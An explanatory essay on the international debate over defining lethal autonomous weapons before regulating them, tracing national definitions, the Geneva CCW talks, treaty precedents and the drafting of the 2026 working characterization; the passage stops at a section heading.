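# Must lethal autonomous weapons be precisely defined before they can be regulated?

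## The Geneva talks and the first national definitions, 2012 to 2019

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is, roughly, a weapon that can find, choose and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have argued since 2014 about what the term covers and whether they must settle that before writing rules. Russia and some others want a definition first, while the International Committee of the Red Cross and many states would rather regulate what a weapon does.

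States debate lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva, at meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The treaty's bans and restrictions are in separate protocols, one of which outlaws blinding lasers, and the parties can add more. That flexibility attracted the states that first raised the subject. Angela Kane, the UN's disarmament chief at the time, recalls that sixteen countries spoke in favor of taking it to the CCW. In 2013 the parties agreed to hold informal meetings of experts. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to every party and, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, has met every year since 2017.

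The CCW decides by consensus, so a proposal fails if a single party objects. A state that doesn't want new rules can block them without saying so, by asking for an agreed definition and then declining to agree to one. Asking for a definition doesn't prove bad faith, since states have good reasons to want to know what a treaty covers before signing it. But when every party must agree, each additional question that has to be settled first is another point at which one objection can stop the talks.

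Autonomous weapons are already subject to international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. It requires attackers to aim only at military targets, take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive for the military gain. It also forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or that cause unnecessary suffering. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review the legality of new weapons. At its first session, in 2017, the GGE concluded that IHL applies in full to LAWS. The delegates disagree about whether such weapons need further regulation.

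A definition fixes which weapons a legal rule covers. A working characterization is a looser description that keeps delegates talking about the same thing, and they may change it later. The GGE did not agree on even a working characterization until September 2026. In March of that year, the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, reported that international forums still had no agreed definition. National governments had written their own definitions long before then.

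### The American definition

In November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". This includes weapons that a person can override but that otherwise operate on their own. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the targets, or "specific target groups", that a person has selected. The distinction depends on who or what selects the target, not on how sophisticated the machine is.

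Some fairly old weapons meet this test. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security article, cites the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could already detect and destroy radar emitters by itself in the early 1990s.

The test can also classify the same weapon differently depending on how it is used, as American diplomats pointed out to the GGE. Their statement, *Characterization of the systems under consideration* (2020), describes a missile that can recognise tanks. If an operator identifies a particular tank and fires at it, the missile is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends the same missile to circle over an area and attack whatever tanks it finds, it is autonomous. A treaty would avoid this problem if it restricted ways of using weapons instead of listing forbidden objects.

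The directive's wording is less precise than it looks. The scholar Heather Roff objected that "select" and "engage" are open to interpretation, and the phrase "specific target group" went undefined for over ten years. Paul Scharre, who led the original drafting, calls that phrase a source of considerable confusion in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), his annotated edition of the directive. The revised directive, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), left the core of the definition alone, apart from shortening "human operator" to "operator", but it explained "specific target group". The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks, for example, but not every tank of a given model. Just Security describes a case that the new text leaves open, in which a commander sends a swarm of drones against one tank formation and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear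 whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

The revision also created a working group to advise Pentagon offices on whether a weapon needs special approval. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordered a further update within 90 days and annual reviews after that.

The Pentagon therefore applied its rules for more than a decade using a definition with a gap in it, which it fixed while the rules were in force. This is decent evidence that regulation can start before the wording is exact. It is weaker evidence about treaties, because nobody in Geneva has the authority that officials in Washington have to decide borderline cases.

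### The British definition and its withdrawal

Britain defined autonomy much more narrowly. In its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft, the UK Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system would also choose its own course of action from several alternatives, and could do so without human oversight. The ministry called a machine that follows preset rules to a predictable result "automated", however complicated its task. It concluded that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and were unlikely to exist soon, and said Britain had no intention of developing them.

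The British campaign group Article 36 criticised this definition as "narrow and futuristic" in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*. It objected that the ministry had promised not to develop a machine nobody could build, while leaving itself free to develop weapons in which software repeatedly picks the targets, since no designer would claim that the software "understands" anything. In 2018 a House of Lords committee described the definition as "clearly out of step" with those of other countries, as Article 36 reported in *Lords AI committee*. Army Technology quoted the same committee's warning about "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory".

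The ministry's doctrine did offer a partial answer. It promised human control over the operation of all British weapons, including automated ones, so the safeguard did not depend on how "autonomous" was defined. I think this is a better reply than critics allowed, but it shifts the difficulty to defining "human control".

 Article 36 pointed out that the ministry had never spelled out how much human control it required, beyond a person setting the machine's parameters.

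The UK Ministry of Defence later withdrew its doctrine, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, in favour of a publication on air power, and the government then showed little interest in a replacement definition. In December 2023 another Lords committee urged it to adopt one, even provisionally. When the House of Lords debated the committee's report (*Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024), one peer complained of having to make "a series of inferential leaps" to guess what the government meant by autonomy. Earl Attlee argued against a definition because it might exclude developments nobody had anticipated.

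British officials had meanwhile begun to describe the subject by function. A witness before a UK Parliament committee quoted their preferred formula, "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets", which does not mention intent or understanding. Also in 2023, while declining to adopt a definition at home, Britain joined the United States and several allies in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons to the GGE. The articles built on existing humanitarian law.

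### China's five characteristics

China submitted its own description to the GGE in April 2018. Austin Wyatt, in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, goes through its five characteristics:

1. Lethality: the device carries a sufficient payload to kill.
2. Autonomy: there is an "absence of human intervention and control" during the entire execution of a task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once the device has started, nobody can stop it.
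4. Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its own capabilities beyond what people expected.

Within days the Chinese delegation supported banning the use of such weapons. Campaigners welcomed the news until people read the delegation's statement alongside the paper. Lawfare observed that the paper characterized autonomous weapons very narrowly, with many exclusions. Wyatt doubts that any state would field a weapon it could not switch off, and notes that humanitarian law already forbids weapons that cannot discriminate. On this reading, China had endorsed a ban on using weapons that nobody wanted, some of which were already illegal.

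Chinese delegates have rejected the charge that China's definition is too narrow, according to *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online post that quotes a journal article. The People's Republic of China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) gives a fuller defence. It argues that much of the relevant technology has civilian uses, so the wider the discussion spreads, the more disagreement it will cause and the less it will achieve. China also feared that general prohibitions would weaken legitimate national defence. The argument about consensus has some force, since a narrow ban is easier to agree, but it does not show that the narrow ban would cover any weapon.

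The 2022 paper also divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" systems. The five characteristics now describe the unacceptable ones, and the Chinese government proposed a legal ban on weapons that have all five, modeled on the protocol against blinding lasers. Acceptable systems may be highly autonomous, but they stay under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and they comply with humanitarian law. Each country would regulate these in its own way.

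The two classes leave a large gap between them. A weapon that cannot be recalled after launch, but that attacks only tanks and never learns, would fit neither class. It lacks two of the five marks of an unacceptable system, and it fails the test for an acceptable one because nobody can suspend it. China called the list of characteristics open-ended and invited more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, so it may have meant to deal with such cases later. It also insisted in the same paper that settling the definition was the key to negotiating any practical controls.

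### One ship's gun under three definitions

Phalanx, which entered service in the 1980s, is a radar-guided gun that navies mount on ships as a last defence against incoming missiles. In its automatic mode, the crew sets the parameters and switches it on. When the radar detects an approaching object, the computer checks its track against those parameters, and the gun fires if they match. No sailor chooses the individual missile, because there isn't time, but a sailor can stop the gun.

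Phalanx in this mode is autonomous by the American test because, once activated, it selects and engages targets without further intervention. The sailor's ability to halt it places it in a subclass, "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), describing the same directive, treats supervised systems as a separate category from LAWS, which would mean that Phalanx in this mode is not a LAWS. However, the directive's own glossary includes supervised weapons in its definition of autonomous weapons.

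The British doctrine names Phalanx as an automated system. The gun applies rules that people wrote in advance. It cannot understand what the ship's captain is trying to achieve, so it falls well short of the 2017 threshold.

China's description also excludes Phalanx, but for different reasons. Wyatt points to the third characteristic, which Phalanx lacks because a human overseer can override it. Phalanx also lacks the fourth, because it fires only within set limits, and the fifth, because it does not teach itself new functions. Under the 2022 scheme, Phalanx appears to be an acceptable system if its crew can suspend it at any time and uses it lawfully.

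The three governments asked different questions about the same gun. The United States asked whether it picks its own targets, Britain whether it understands orders, and China whether it has escaped all control. Their answers also had different consequences. The American directive prohibits nothing. It requires an additional review by senior officials for weapons that count as autonomous, and the 2023 text waives even that for supervised systems that defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other objects. The Pentagon could adopt a wide definition because it restricted the weapons it covered so little. Britain had linked its definition to a promise never to develop such weapons, and China had linked its own to a ban. If either government had used the American wording, it would have been renouncing guns like Phalanx. The British ministry came close to admitting the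 connection when it wrote that its terms mattered because they were "tied to UK policy on the use of autonomous weapons".

If that is right, much of the disagreement over how to define an autonomous weapon was about whether and how such weapons would be regulated, and more careful drafting would not have ended it.

### The American case against negotiating a definition

The United States made a related point just before the GGE first met. In *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), it held that the group did not need a working definition and should identify general characteristics instead. It argued that lawyers usually write a legal definition for a particular rule. One CCW protocol, for example, defines a "remotely-delivered mine" because it restricts such mines and readers have to know which mines it covers. The parties had not decided to negotiate any rule on LAWS,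 so on this argument a definition would have had no use, and delegates would have spent their time negotiating what it covered instead of learning about the weapons.

In the paper, the diplomats also warned against including levels of autonomy or types of machine reasoning in a definition, since engineers would soon make any such scheme obsolete. They compared these details to whether a rocket burns solid or liquid fuel, which makes no difference under the law of war because the law governs how people use the rocket. They then offered the Pentagon's own definitions as an illustration, including the list of things the directive does not cover, such as mines and cyber operations. Those exclusions support the American argument because they make sense only for an internal policy with a particular purpose.

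This reasoning also served the interests of the United States, which did not want a ban and said outright that a working definition should not be written to describe weapons that ought to be banned. If a definition has to wait for a decision to make rules, and a government is in no hurry to decide, both may be put off indefinitely. In the early GGE sessions, the view that talks could go ahead without a definition suited governments that wanted no treaty as well as those that wanted one quickly.

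### From informal meetings to the guiding principles

The experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and reported to the regular meetings of the CCW parties. The GGE held its first session from 13 to 17 November 2017. Ray Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, a daily report from the conference, judged that most states present already saw a legally binding instrument as the best option.

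Delegations from 84 countries attended the next session, in April 2018, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018). They spent the first two days on characterization. The chair of the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS described four approaches in the *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018). Delegates could separate relevant features from irrelevant ones, or compile a master list and test each entry against technical, legal or security criteria. They could also examine which decisions people hand over to machines and who remains accountable, or start from the effects they wanted to prevent.

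None of the four definitions won agreement. Some delegations thought the talks concerned only future weapons, while others believed the weapons already existed. They also disagreed about whether a system had to be lethal to count, and whether a stop button put it out of scope. They discussed whether the mandate covered close-in weapons such as the Phalanx gun, which engage incoming targets within set parameters. One presentation described an existing defence system against rockets and mortar shells that combines human decisions with automation.

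The talks moved forward by postponing the disputed questions. The chair recorded a feeling among delegations that lethality, the stop button and whether LAWS existed could be discussed later, and that they did not need to agree on every characteristic at the outset. Some delegations went further and said that policy should drive definitions, "not the other way around".

By the end of 2018 the group had ten guiding principles. In 2019 it added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction, and the CCW parties endorsed them all that November. Under the principles, humanitarian law continues to apply to these weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them. States should assess and reduce risks when they design, test and deploy the weapons, and policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were human.

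The principles came without a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The delegates avoided the need for one partly by using a phrase from the 2013 mandate, "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". A text about technologies "in the area of" these weapons does not have to specify which systems count as such weapons. The CCW could therefore reach consensus without a definition, and Russia, China and the United States all joined it. But the principles bind nobody and prohibit no weapon, so no government had to work out which of its own systems it would lose. In the same 2019 report, the group said that a common understanding of the concepts and characteristics of LAWS "could aid" its further work.

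## The demand for a definition first and the proposals to regulate functions, 2017 to 2023

Russia took the definition-first position, that states must agree what LAWS are before they negotiate any rules for them. Its paper for the April 2018 session, *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions*, said that the talks could hardly advance "without preliminary clarification" of a working definition.

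Several governments agreed that a definition was urgent, including Argentina, which already supported a ban. *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 4*, a November 2017 bulletin on the Geneva meetings from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, reports that Argentina asked for a precise and unequivocal definition, Ireland saw an urgent need for a working one, and Italy thought the rest of the GGE's work could build on a definition. Sweden warned that a technical definition would run into problems because the technology also has civilian uses, and Israel thought it was too difficult to define the weapons yet. In its 2022 paper, China also wanted a definition first.

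### Russia's definition and its reasons

The Russian delegation required a definition to describe the types of weapons it covered and the conditions for producing, testing and using them. The definition also had to allow for future developments and be understood in the same way by scientists, engineers, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists. Few definitions in any arms treaty would meet these requirements. The first would also have made delegates write much of the treaty before they could start negotiating it, because a text that sets conditions for producing and using a weapon is already a set of rules.

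The delegation also quoted the Russian defence ministry's definition of an autonomous weapon system, which includes unmanned equipment working "under remote control by an operator". Under that definition, an ordinary remote-controlled robot is autonomous. A year later, Russia proposed a much narrower definition to the GGE. Its paper *Potential Opportunities and Limitations of Military Uses of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019) defined fully autonomous systems as "unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carry out combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator".

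The words "other than ordnance" exclude mines and missiles from the definition, and probably one-way attack drones like the Harpy. Russia also excluded drones in general by name, calling them merely highly automated. It insisted that people must be able to intervene in an autonomous weapon's operation and shut it down. If "involvement" includes a person supervising the weapon who can shut it down, the definition covers only weapons that Russia thought nobody should build, which makes it close to China's.

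Russia wanted to go slowly, arguing that no LAWS existed yet and that the talks were therefore "speculative discussions divorced from reality". It also warned that restrictions might hold back civilian research on robots and artificial intelligence, and that some states might sort weapons into "good" and "bad" ones to suit their own politics. Its most relevant objection here was to the functional approach, which sets rules by what a weapon does, whatever technology it uses. Supporters of this approach concentrate on the "critical functions" of identifying, selecting and engaging a target. Russia said that a definition based on these functions alone would include highly automated weapons already in service, which it considered more accurate than human operators and therefore safer for civilians.

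A definition probably would not have changed Russia's mind about a treaty. At the GGE's first session, Russia opposed any concrete result, even an interim one, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 5*. In its *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), Russia called further progress "problematic" without a common understanding, but also rejected a binding instrument outright and held that existing law was enough. An unnamed participant in the 2017 session, quoted in Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations* (2017), said the lack of progress served Russian interests. Paul Scharre remarked in the same article that Russian arms companies were boasting of autonomous weapons while their government said there were none to discuss. The analyst Sam Bendett was more charitable and thought the Russians were also unsure how such machines would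 work in battle.

### What the argument gets right

The case for defining the weapons first doesn't depend on Russia's motives. A government that signs a treaty has to tell its armed forces which weapons to modify or scrap, and it can't do that or estimate the cost without knowing what the treaty covers. Loose wording is most dangerous for the states with the largest number of affected weapons, many of which protect people.

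In March 2016, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) discussed autonomous weapons with officials from twenty countries. According to the ICRC's report of the meeting, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), one speaker described a system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at military bases, and said that nobody had reported civilian harm from it in eleven years. Another described Trophy, which sits on a tank and fires small metal balls at incoming rocket-propelled grenades. Both systems pick their own targets once somebody has switched them on. Some participants thought that a definition based on selecting and attacking targets was too broad for regulation because it included weapons that states regard as legal. One said that states would need a narrower definition before they agreed to any rules.

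Some supporters of regulation also start from the importance of the definition. The Danish Institute for International Studies' *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them* observed that a formal definition would help determine which systems states may keep, but proposed regulating the weapons' critical functions.

All this shows that a state needs to know a treaty's scope before it signs, but this doesn't mean it needs to know the scope before it negotiates. States can work out the scope and the duties together, then accept or refuse the finished text. A government that wants a definition first might answer that negotiations gather momentum, and that once most states have promised a ban, they may define it to cover other states' weapons rather than their own. The history of cluster munitions bears on both arguments.

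### Cluster munitions, blinding lasers and landmines

A cluster munition scatters small explosive charges over a wide area, and those that fail to explode go on killing civilians for years. In Oslo in February 2007, 46 governments promised to conclude, by the end of 2008, a treaty banning cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians. They had not agreed which munitions fit that description, and they argued about the definition over several conferences before settling it in Dublin in May 2008, when 107 states adopted the treaty.

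The definition they reached is precise. A weapon is exempt from the ban if it carries fewer than ten explosive submunitions and each weighs more than four kilograms, detects and engages a single target object, and can both destroy and deactivate itself electronically. So states can commit to a ban, negotiate it, and settle its exact scope last.

But they did this outside the CCW, and the states with most reason to block the definition, the United States, Russia and China, stayed away from Dublin. In 2017 the head of the Russian delegation to the CCW complained that the treaty's definition had been tailored to the interests of particular countries. Governments that want a definition first fear the same outcome. The precedent shows that willing states can agree on a definition late in negotiations, but not that unwilling states will.

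Cluster munitions are also easier to define than autonomy. An inspector can count and weigh submunitions, but a missile's autonomy may depend on its software or, as the American diplomats pointed out, on how an operator uses it on a given day. The ICRC (2021) warned in its background paper on autonomous weapons that many remote-controlled weapons could begin attacking by themselves after a software upgrade, or merely a change of doctrine. In the 2008 exemption, the drafters treated a submunition's ability to find its own target with sensors as one of the safeguards, even though that ability makes it an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's description.

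The protocol on blinding lasers is a closer match, because the CCW parties adopted it by consensus in 1995. It bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. Lasers that measure distances or guide bombs remain legal, even if they blind someone by accident. The drafters specified the banned purpose and defined permanent blindness precisely, using a score on an eye chart, but they left "laser" undefined.

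This weakens Russia's argument that nobody can regulate a weapon without working examples. According to TechSpot's *Russia says an international ban won't prevent it building killer robots*, Russia conceded in 2017 that states had previously banned weapons in advance, but objected that LAWS were a "by far more complex and wide class of weapons". The objection is fair about autonomy in general, but it fits badly with Russia's proposal two years later to confine the talks to a very small class.

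The laser formula doesn't transfer directly, because blinding people is a purpose and autonomy is not. Engineers build the same ability to choose a target into a gun that protects a ship and a drone that hunts people, so a ban on weapons "designed to be autonomous" would cover both. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) also attributes the laser ban's success partly to the fact that armies had not yet fielded the weapons. By contrast, armies have fielded autonomous weapons for decades.

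Landmines may be the most useful precedent, although delegates seldom think of them as autonomous. The ICRC calls mines that explode on contact rudimentary autonomous weapons, because they detect a person or vehicle and explode without any human decision. In 1997 most states banned mines designed to explode when a person touches or comes near them, but not anti-vehicle mines. They prohibited one kind of autonomous weapon by specifying what triggers it, without having to define autonomy.

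### The Red Cross proposal of 2021

On 12 May 2021 the ICRC called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons. Since 2015 it had urged states to set limits, without saying whether these should be law, policy or shared practice. Peter Maurer, then its president, said that new law would clarify how existing rules constrain these weapons and add to those rules, especially on ethical questions.

The ICRC began by broadly describing an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person launches it or switches it on, its sensors compare what they detect with a "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle, and a match triggers the strike. The user doesn't choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the weapon will hit it. The test is whether a person chooses the specific target, so the description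 includes the Phalanx gun, Trophy and landmines, and doesn't require artificial intelligence.

The ICRC then proposed that states prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapons. The first is those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Humanitarian law already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, and a commander can't direct a strike without foreseeing what will trigger it. The ICRC was particularly worried about machine learning that changes a weapon's targeting while it is in use. The second is autonomous weapons that people design or use to attack human beings. The reasons are partly ethical and partly legal, since a soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded is immediately protected from attack, and a sensor may not detect the change.

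Every other autonomous weapon would remain legal, subject to limits. States might allow attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as missiles and warships. They would limit how long and over what area a weapon operates, and the scale of its use, including the number of attacks. They might confine it to places without civilians. Operators would have to supervise it and be able to step in or switch it off.

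Under the ICRC's proposal, the Phalanx gun is an autonomous weapon but not a banned one, and a crew that uses it against missiles at sea already respects most of the limits. Britain and China had kept such guns out of their definitions. The ICRC could include them because calling a weapon autonomous had few consequences by itself.

The proposal still needs a definition, because somebody would have to decide what falls outside the scope clause "selects and applies force to targets without human intervention". *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), an updated edition of the ICRC's legal paper, excludes weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already picked, and software that only advises commanders. But if a commander picks out a formation of tanks and the weapon decides which tank to hit, it still isn't obvious whether a person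 has chosen "the specific target". The Pentagon had the same problem with its "target groups".

Most of the difficult distinctions move into the rules. Negotiators would have to decide how much prediction is "sufficient", and whether a weapon that targets trucks is attacking their drivers. The fear of losing defensive weapons also remains. A tank with the Trophy defensive system may well fight in a city, and a rule confining autonomous weapons to places without civilians would stop its crew from switching the system on. The ICRC offered that restriction as an example of a possible limit in 2021 and considered it essential by 2025. A government with such tanks would have good reason to object, but an exception for shooting down incoming munitions would address its objection better than a narrower definition of autonomy.

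### Meaningful human control

Another way to regulate without a definition is to specify what people must do rather than what the machine is. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and it spread quickly through the Geneva talks. At the ICRC's 2016 meeting, Richard Moyes of Article 36 presented the idea as control "over individual attacks", which is more demanding than control over a weapon in general. The ICRC found that by then government experts broadly agreed that people must keep "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" control. They were much less clear about what kind of control, or how much.

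Critics object that this only moves the vagueness from "autonomous" to "meaningful". Russia doubted in 2018 that anyone could work out criteria for a sufficient level of control, and in 2021 it dismissed the concept as having no general relevance to law. Russia accepted that people must control these weapons, but wanted each state to choose the method. In the Lieber Institute article *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Gerald Mako of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum found that Russia still rejected a common standard.

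Although the objection is partly right, humanitarian law already depends on vague words. Commanders must take "feasible" precautions and avoid "excessive" civilian harm, and no treaty defines either term numerically. Armies have given those words meaning through manuals, training and trials, but they have not yet done so for "meaningful human control".

A vague word also causes fewer problems in a treaty's requirements than in its scope. If "autonomous" is unclear, a state can argue that the treaty doesn't apply to its weapon. If the treaty clearly applies but "meaningful human control" is unclear, the state has to explain how it controls the weapon, and others can dispute the explanation. This advantage disappears if the treaty bans "weapons without meaningful human control" and has no rules for other weapons, because the treaty's scope then depends on what "meaningful" means.

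In 2020, the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute tried to spell out what "meaningful human control" requires. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* explains the three types of control they said armies should combine. The first restricts the weapon itself, for instance its targets. The second controls the surroundings, for instance by keeping civilians away, and the third lets people supervise the weapon and intervene. The ICRC proposed much the same limits as rules a year later, and a lawyer can check them more easily than whether control is "meaningful".

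Human control isn't sufficient either. Mako describes Russian drones in Ukraine that trail a fibre-optic cable so the pilot can see and steer them even under jamming. Russian forces have used them to hunt civilians, and a person made every decision to do so.

### The campaigners' scope and the European line

Campaigners had to decide for themselves which weapons a treaty should cover. When Human Rights Watch and its allies launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, they wanted a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", and critics could reasonably ask which weapons were fully autonomous. By 2020, Human Rights Watch and the Campaign were instead proposing a treaty that would apply to every weapon that selects and engages targets based on sensor readings, so that the machine's processing, rather than a person, determines what it attacks. States would accept a general duty to keep meaningful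 human control over the use of force. They would ban weapons that by nature escape such control and weapons that use sensors to target people, and would take specific steps to keep control of the others.

The campaigners' plan is close to the ICRC's. Both cover a wide range of weapons, partly to stop states from using a narrow definition to avoid regulation, and both ban only some of those weapons. The campaigners rely more on the concept of meaningful human control, so its vagueness affects their plan more.

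European governments started out more cautious but reached a similar structure. In 2017 Germany still thought a treaty "premature", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 2*. In 2022 it joined Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden in proposing a two-tier approach. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, states would outlaw fully autonomous lethal weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". They would regulate other lethal weapons "featuring autonomy", keeping people responsible, ensuring "appropriate human control" and reducing risks.

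The line between full and partial autonomy does bring the definition problem back. A commander might send a weapon to patrol an area for a week and attack any tanks it finds, with no way to recall it. Nobody would control it during that week, but an officer in a chain of command would have chosen to launch it. If the launch counts as control, almost no weapon operates "completely" outside it, and the ban, like China's, would cover almost nothing. If the launch doesn't count, states have to say how much control must be missing, and for how long.

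Under the Europeans' scheme, a weapon that fell outside the ban would enter the regulated tier and still need appropriate human control, while under China's it might fall between the two classes. A mistake about where the ban ended would therefore do less harm under the European scheme. The outer limit of the regulated tier also needed clarifying, since "featuring autonomy" could describe a missile that does nothing by itself except steer.

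Reaching Critical Will judged that by 2022 the vast majority of states in the GGE supported some version of two tiers. Russia did not want new law, but it had admitted in 2021 that limits on a weapon's tasks, targets, duration and area of use could make the weapon more predictable and help armies comply with humanitarian law. In May 2023 the GGE adopted by consensus a report that advised states to limit, when necessary, the types of targets and the duration, area and scale of an operation. The delegates agreed on this non-binding advice without agreeing on what a lethal autonomous weapon was.

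## How the working characterization was drafted, 2024 to September 2026

In 2023 the CCW parties gave the GGE the new task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. Governments could now write down what a treaty might contain without saying that they wanted one. They could also work on the scope and the rules at the same time, instead of settling the scope first, which Russia had asked them to do.

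Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group for the three years of this mandate. At its second session in 2024 he gave delegates a "rolling text", a set of draft elements he had assembled from their own proposals and revised until September 2026. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting the week after the talks ended, he credits working on actual wording with moving delegates from "political positioning" to legal, military and technical questions.

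The December 2025 *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) began with the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". This condition partly answered those who wanted the weapons defined first, because a government could accept a broad description of LAWS and still reject the whole text later.

By the summer of 2026, paragraph 25 of the draft characterized LAWS, paragraphs 31 to 34 contained prohibitions, and later paragraphs set conditions for using the weapons that remained legal. European governments had proposed this two-tier structure in 2022. The characterization had no legal effect on its own, as Pakistan's delegate stressed on 31 August, the first day of the last session, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Norway concluded from this that the paragraph could be broad.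 Its delegate said that including a ship's close-in gun would do no harm, because such guns raise no particular concerns about human control. The ICRC (2026) called the draft paragraph "a workable and principled definition" and warned states not to narrow it.

### The wording from draft to draft

The main sentence of paragraph 25 always described, in the same basic form, a combination of weapons and technical components that picks out and attacks a target without human intervention. The lawyer Aurel Sari, who compares the versions in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), reports that the wording in November 2024 was "integrated combination". In December 2025 the chair added "functionally", restored "identify" to the list of functions and dropped a passage defining "lethal", according to Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining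 Concerns* (2026).

The later changes were these:

| | December 2025 | June 2026 | Adopted September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the parts connect | "functionally integrated combination" | "functionally integrated" components | components "operating together" |
| What the system does | "can identify, select, and engage" | unchanged | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging" |
| Loss of life | not in the main sentence | not in the main sentence | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
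| Who does not intervene | "a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "a human operating the system" | "a human being operating the system" |

Three sub-paragraphs follow the main sentence. The first, (a), deals with people who choose targets in advance, (b) deals with attacks that kill nobody, and (c) allows states to change the characterization later and to add or exclude types of weapon.

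An earlier version of the text was wider and treated identifying a target as an alternative to the other functions. Norway called the change "a big concession", because a weapon now has to perform all three functions by itself to meet the characterization.

### One weapon in several places

A radar on one vehicle may find a target, software on a second may choose it, and a launcher on a third may fire. Russia wanted the characterization to cover both this kind of arrangement and weapons contained in a single unit, and thought the phrase "functionally integrated" did so elegantly. Mexico also valued the phrase because it showed that the parts need not be physically joined.

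The United States said the phrase "really doesn't work for us". It wanted to make clear that the system as a whole, rather than each component, identifies targets. Israel feared that the phrase would make outside equipment part of the weapon merely because it sends the weapon information. On the afternoon of 31 August, in den Bosch replaced the phrase with "operate together", which he said "ultimately conveys the same meaning", according to the United Nations transcript. Russia, the United States and Britain accepted the change that afternoon.

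Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. He gives the example of a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not functionally integrated with it, but the two might well be "operating together". In a military network, the sensor that spots a target and the computer that confirms it may change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is the weapon. The word "capable" widens the text further. Read literally, it may cover a sensor merely because the sensor could contribute to an autonomous attack. EJIL: Talk! points out that states party to the first Additional Protocol might then have to review the legality of equipment that is not a weapon.

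Australia told the group that the text was not meant to capture software that only supplies information to LAWS, but that was one delegation's understanding. The loose wording matters less for rules about use, since a commander would have to keep control of an attack whichever sensor found the target. It matters more for duties that apply to equipment, such as legal reviews, and Sari's objection is a good one in those cases.

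### What a weapon can do and what it is for

China wanted to limit the characterization to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Its delegate described equipment that is built to mark or light up targets but might, in extreme circumstances, kill somebody. Israel and India preferred "designed to" to "can". Israel noted that weapons law commonly defines weapons by their design, as the CCW protocols do. India conceded that "primarily designed to" in Protocol III, on incendiary weapons, had led to disputes, but thought "designed to" alone was different.

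In den Bosch objected to a test of purpose by citing the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which soldiers found was also the most effective weapon against tanks. Norway called design intent "a very fickle thing to prove" and added that few weapons are designed specifically to kill people. Most are designed to produce a physical effect, which armies use for various purposes. With a test of purpose, the text would therefore cover only anti-personnel weapons. These objections are especially strong for autonomous weapons, because their software can change while their official purpose stays the same.

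When the chair's new draft omitted "can", Russia and the United States both asked for it back. The adopted paragraph has "is capable of". Before the group adopted it on 4 September, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, read out the understandings on which the group had proceeded. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, he said that the words "is capable of" in the paragraph "govern the whole of what follows". A system's purpose and primary function are irrelevant, and he noted that the group had considered proposals to include them but had not adopted them.

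### Whether the weapon has to kill

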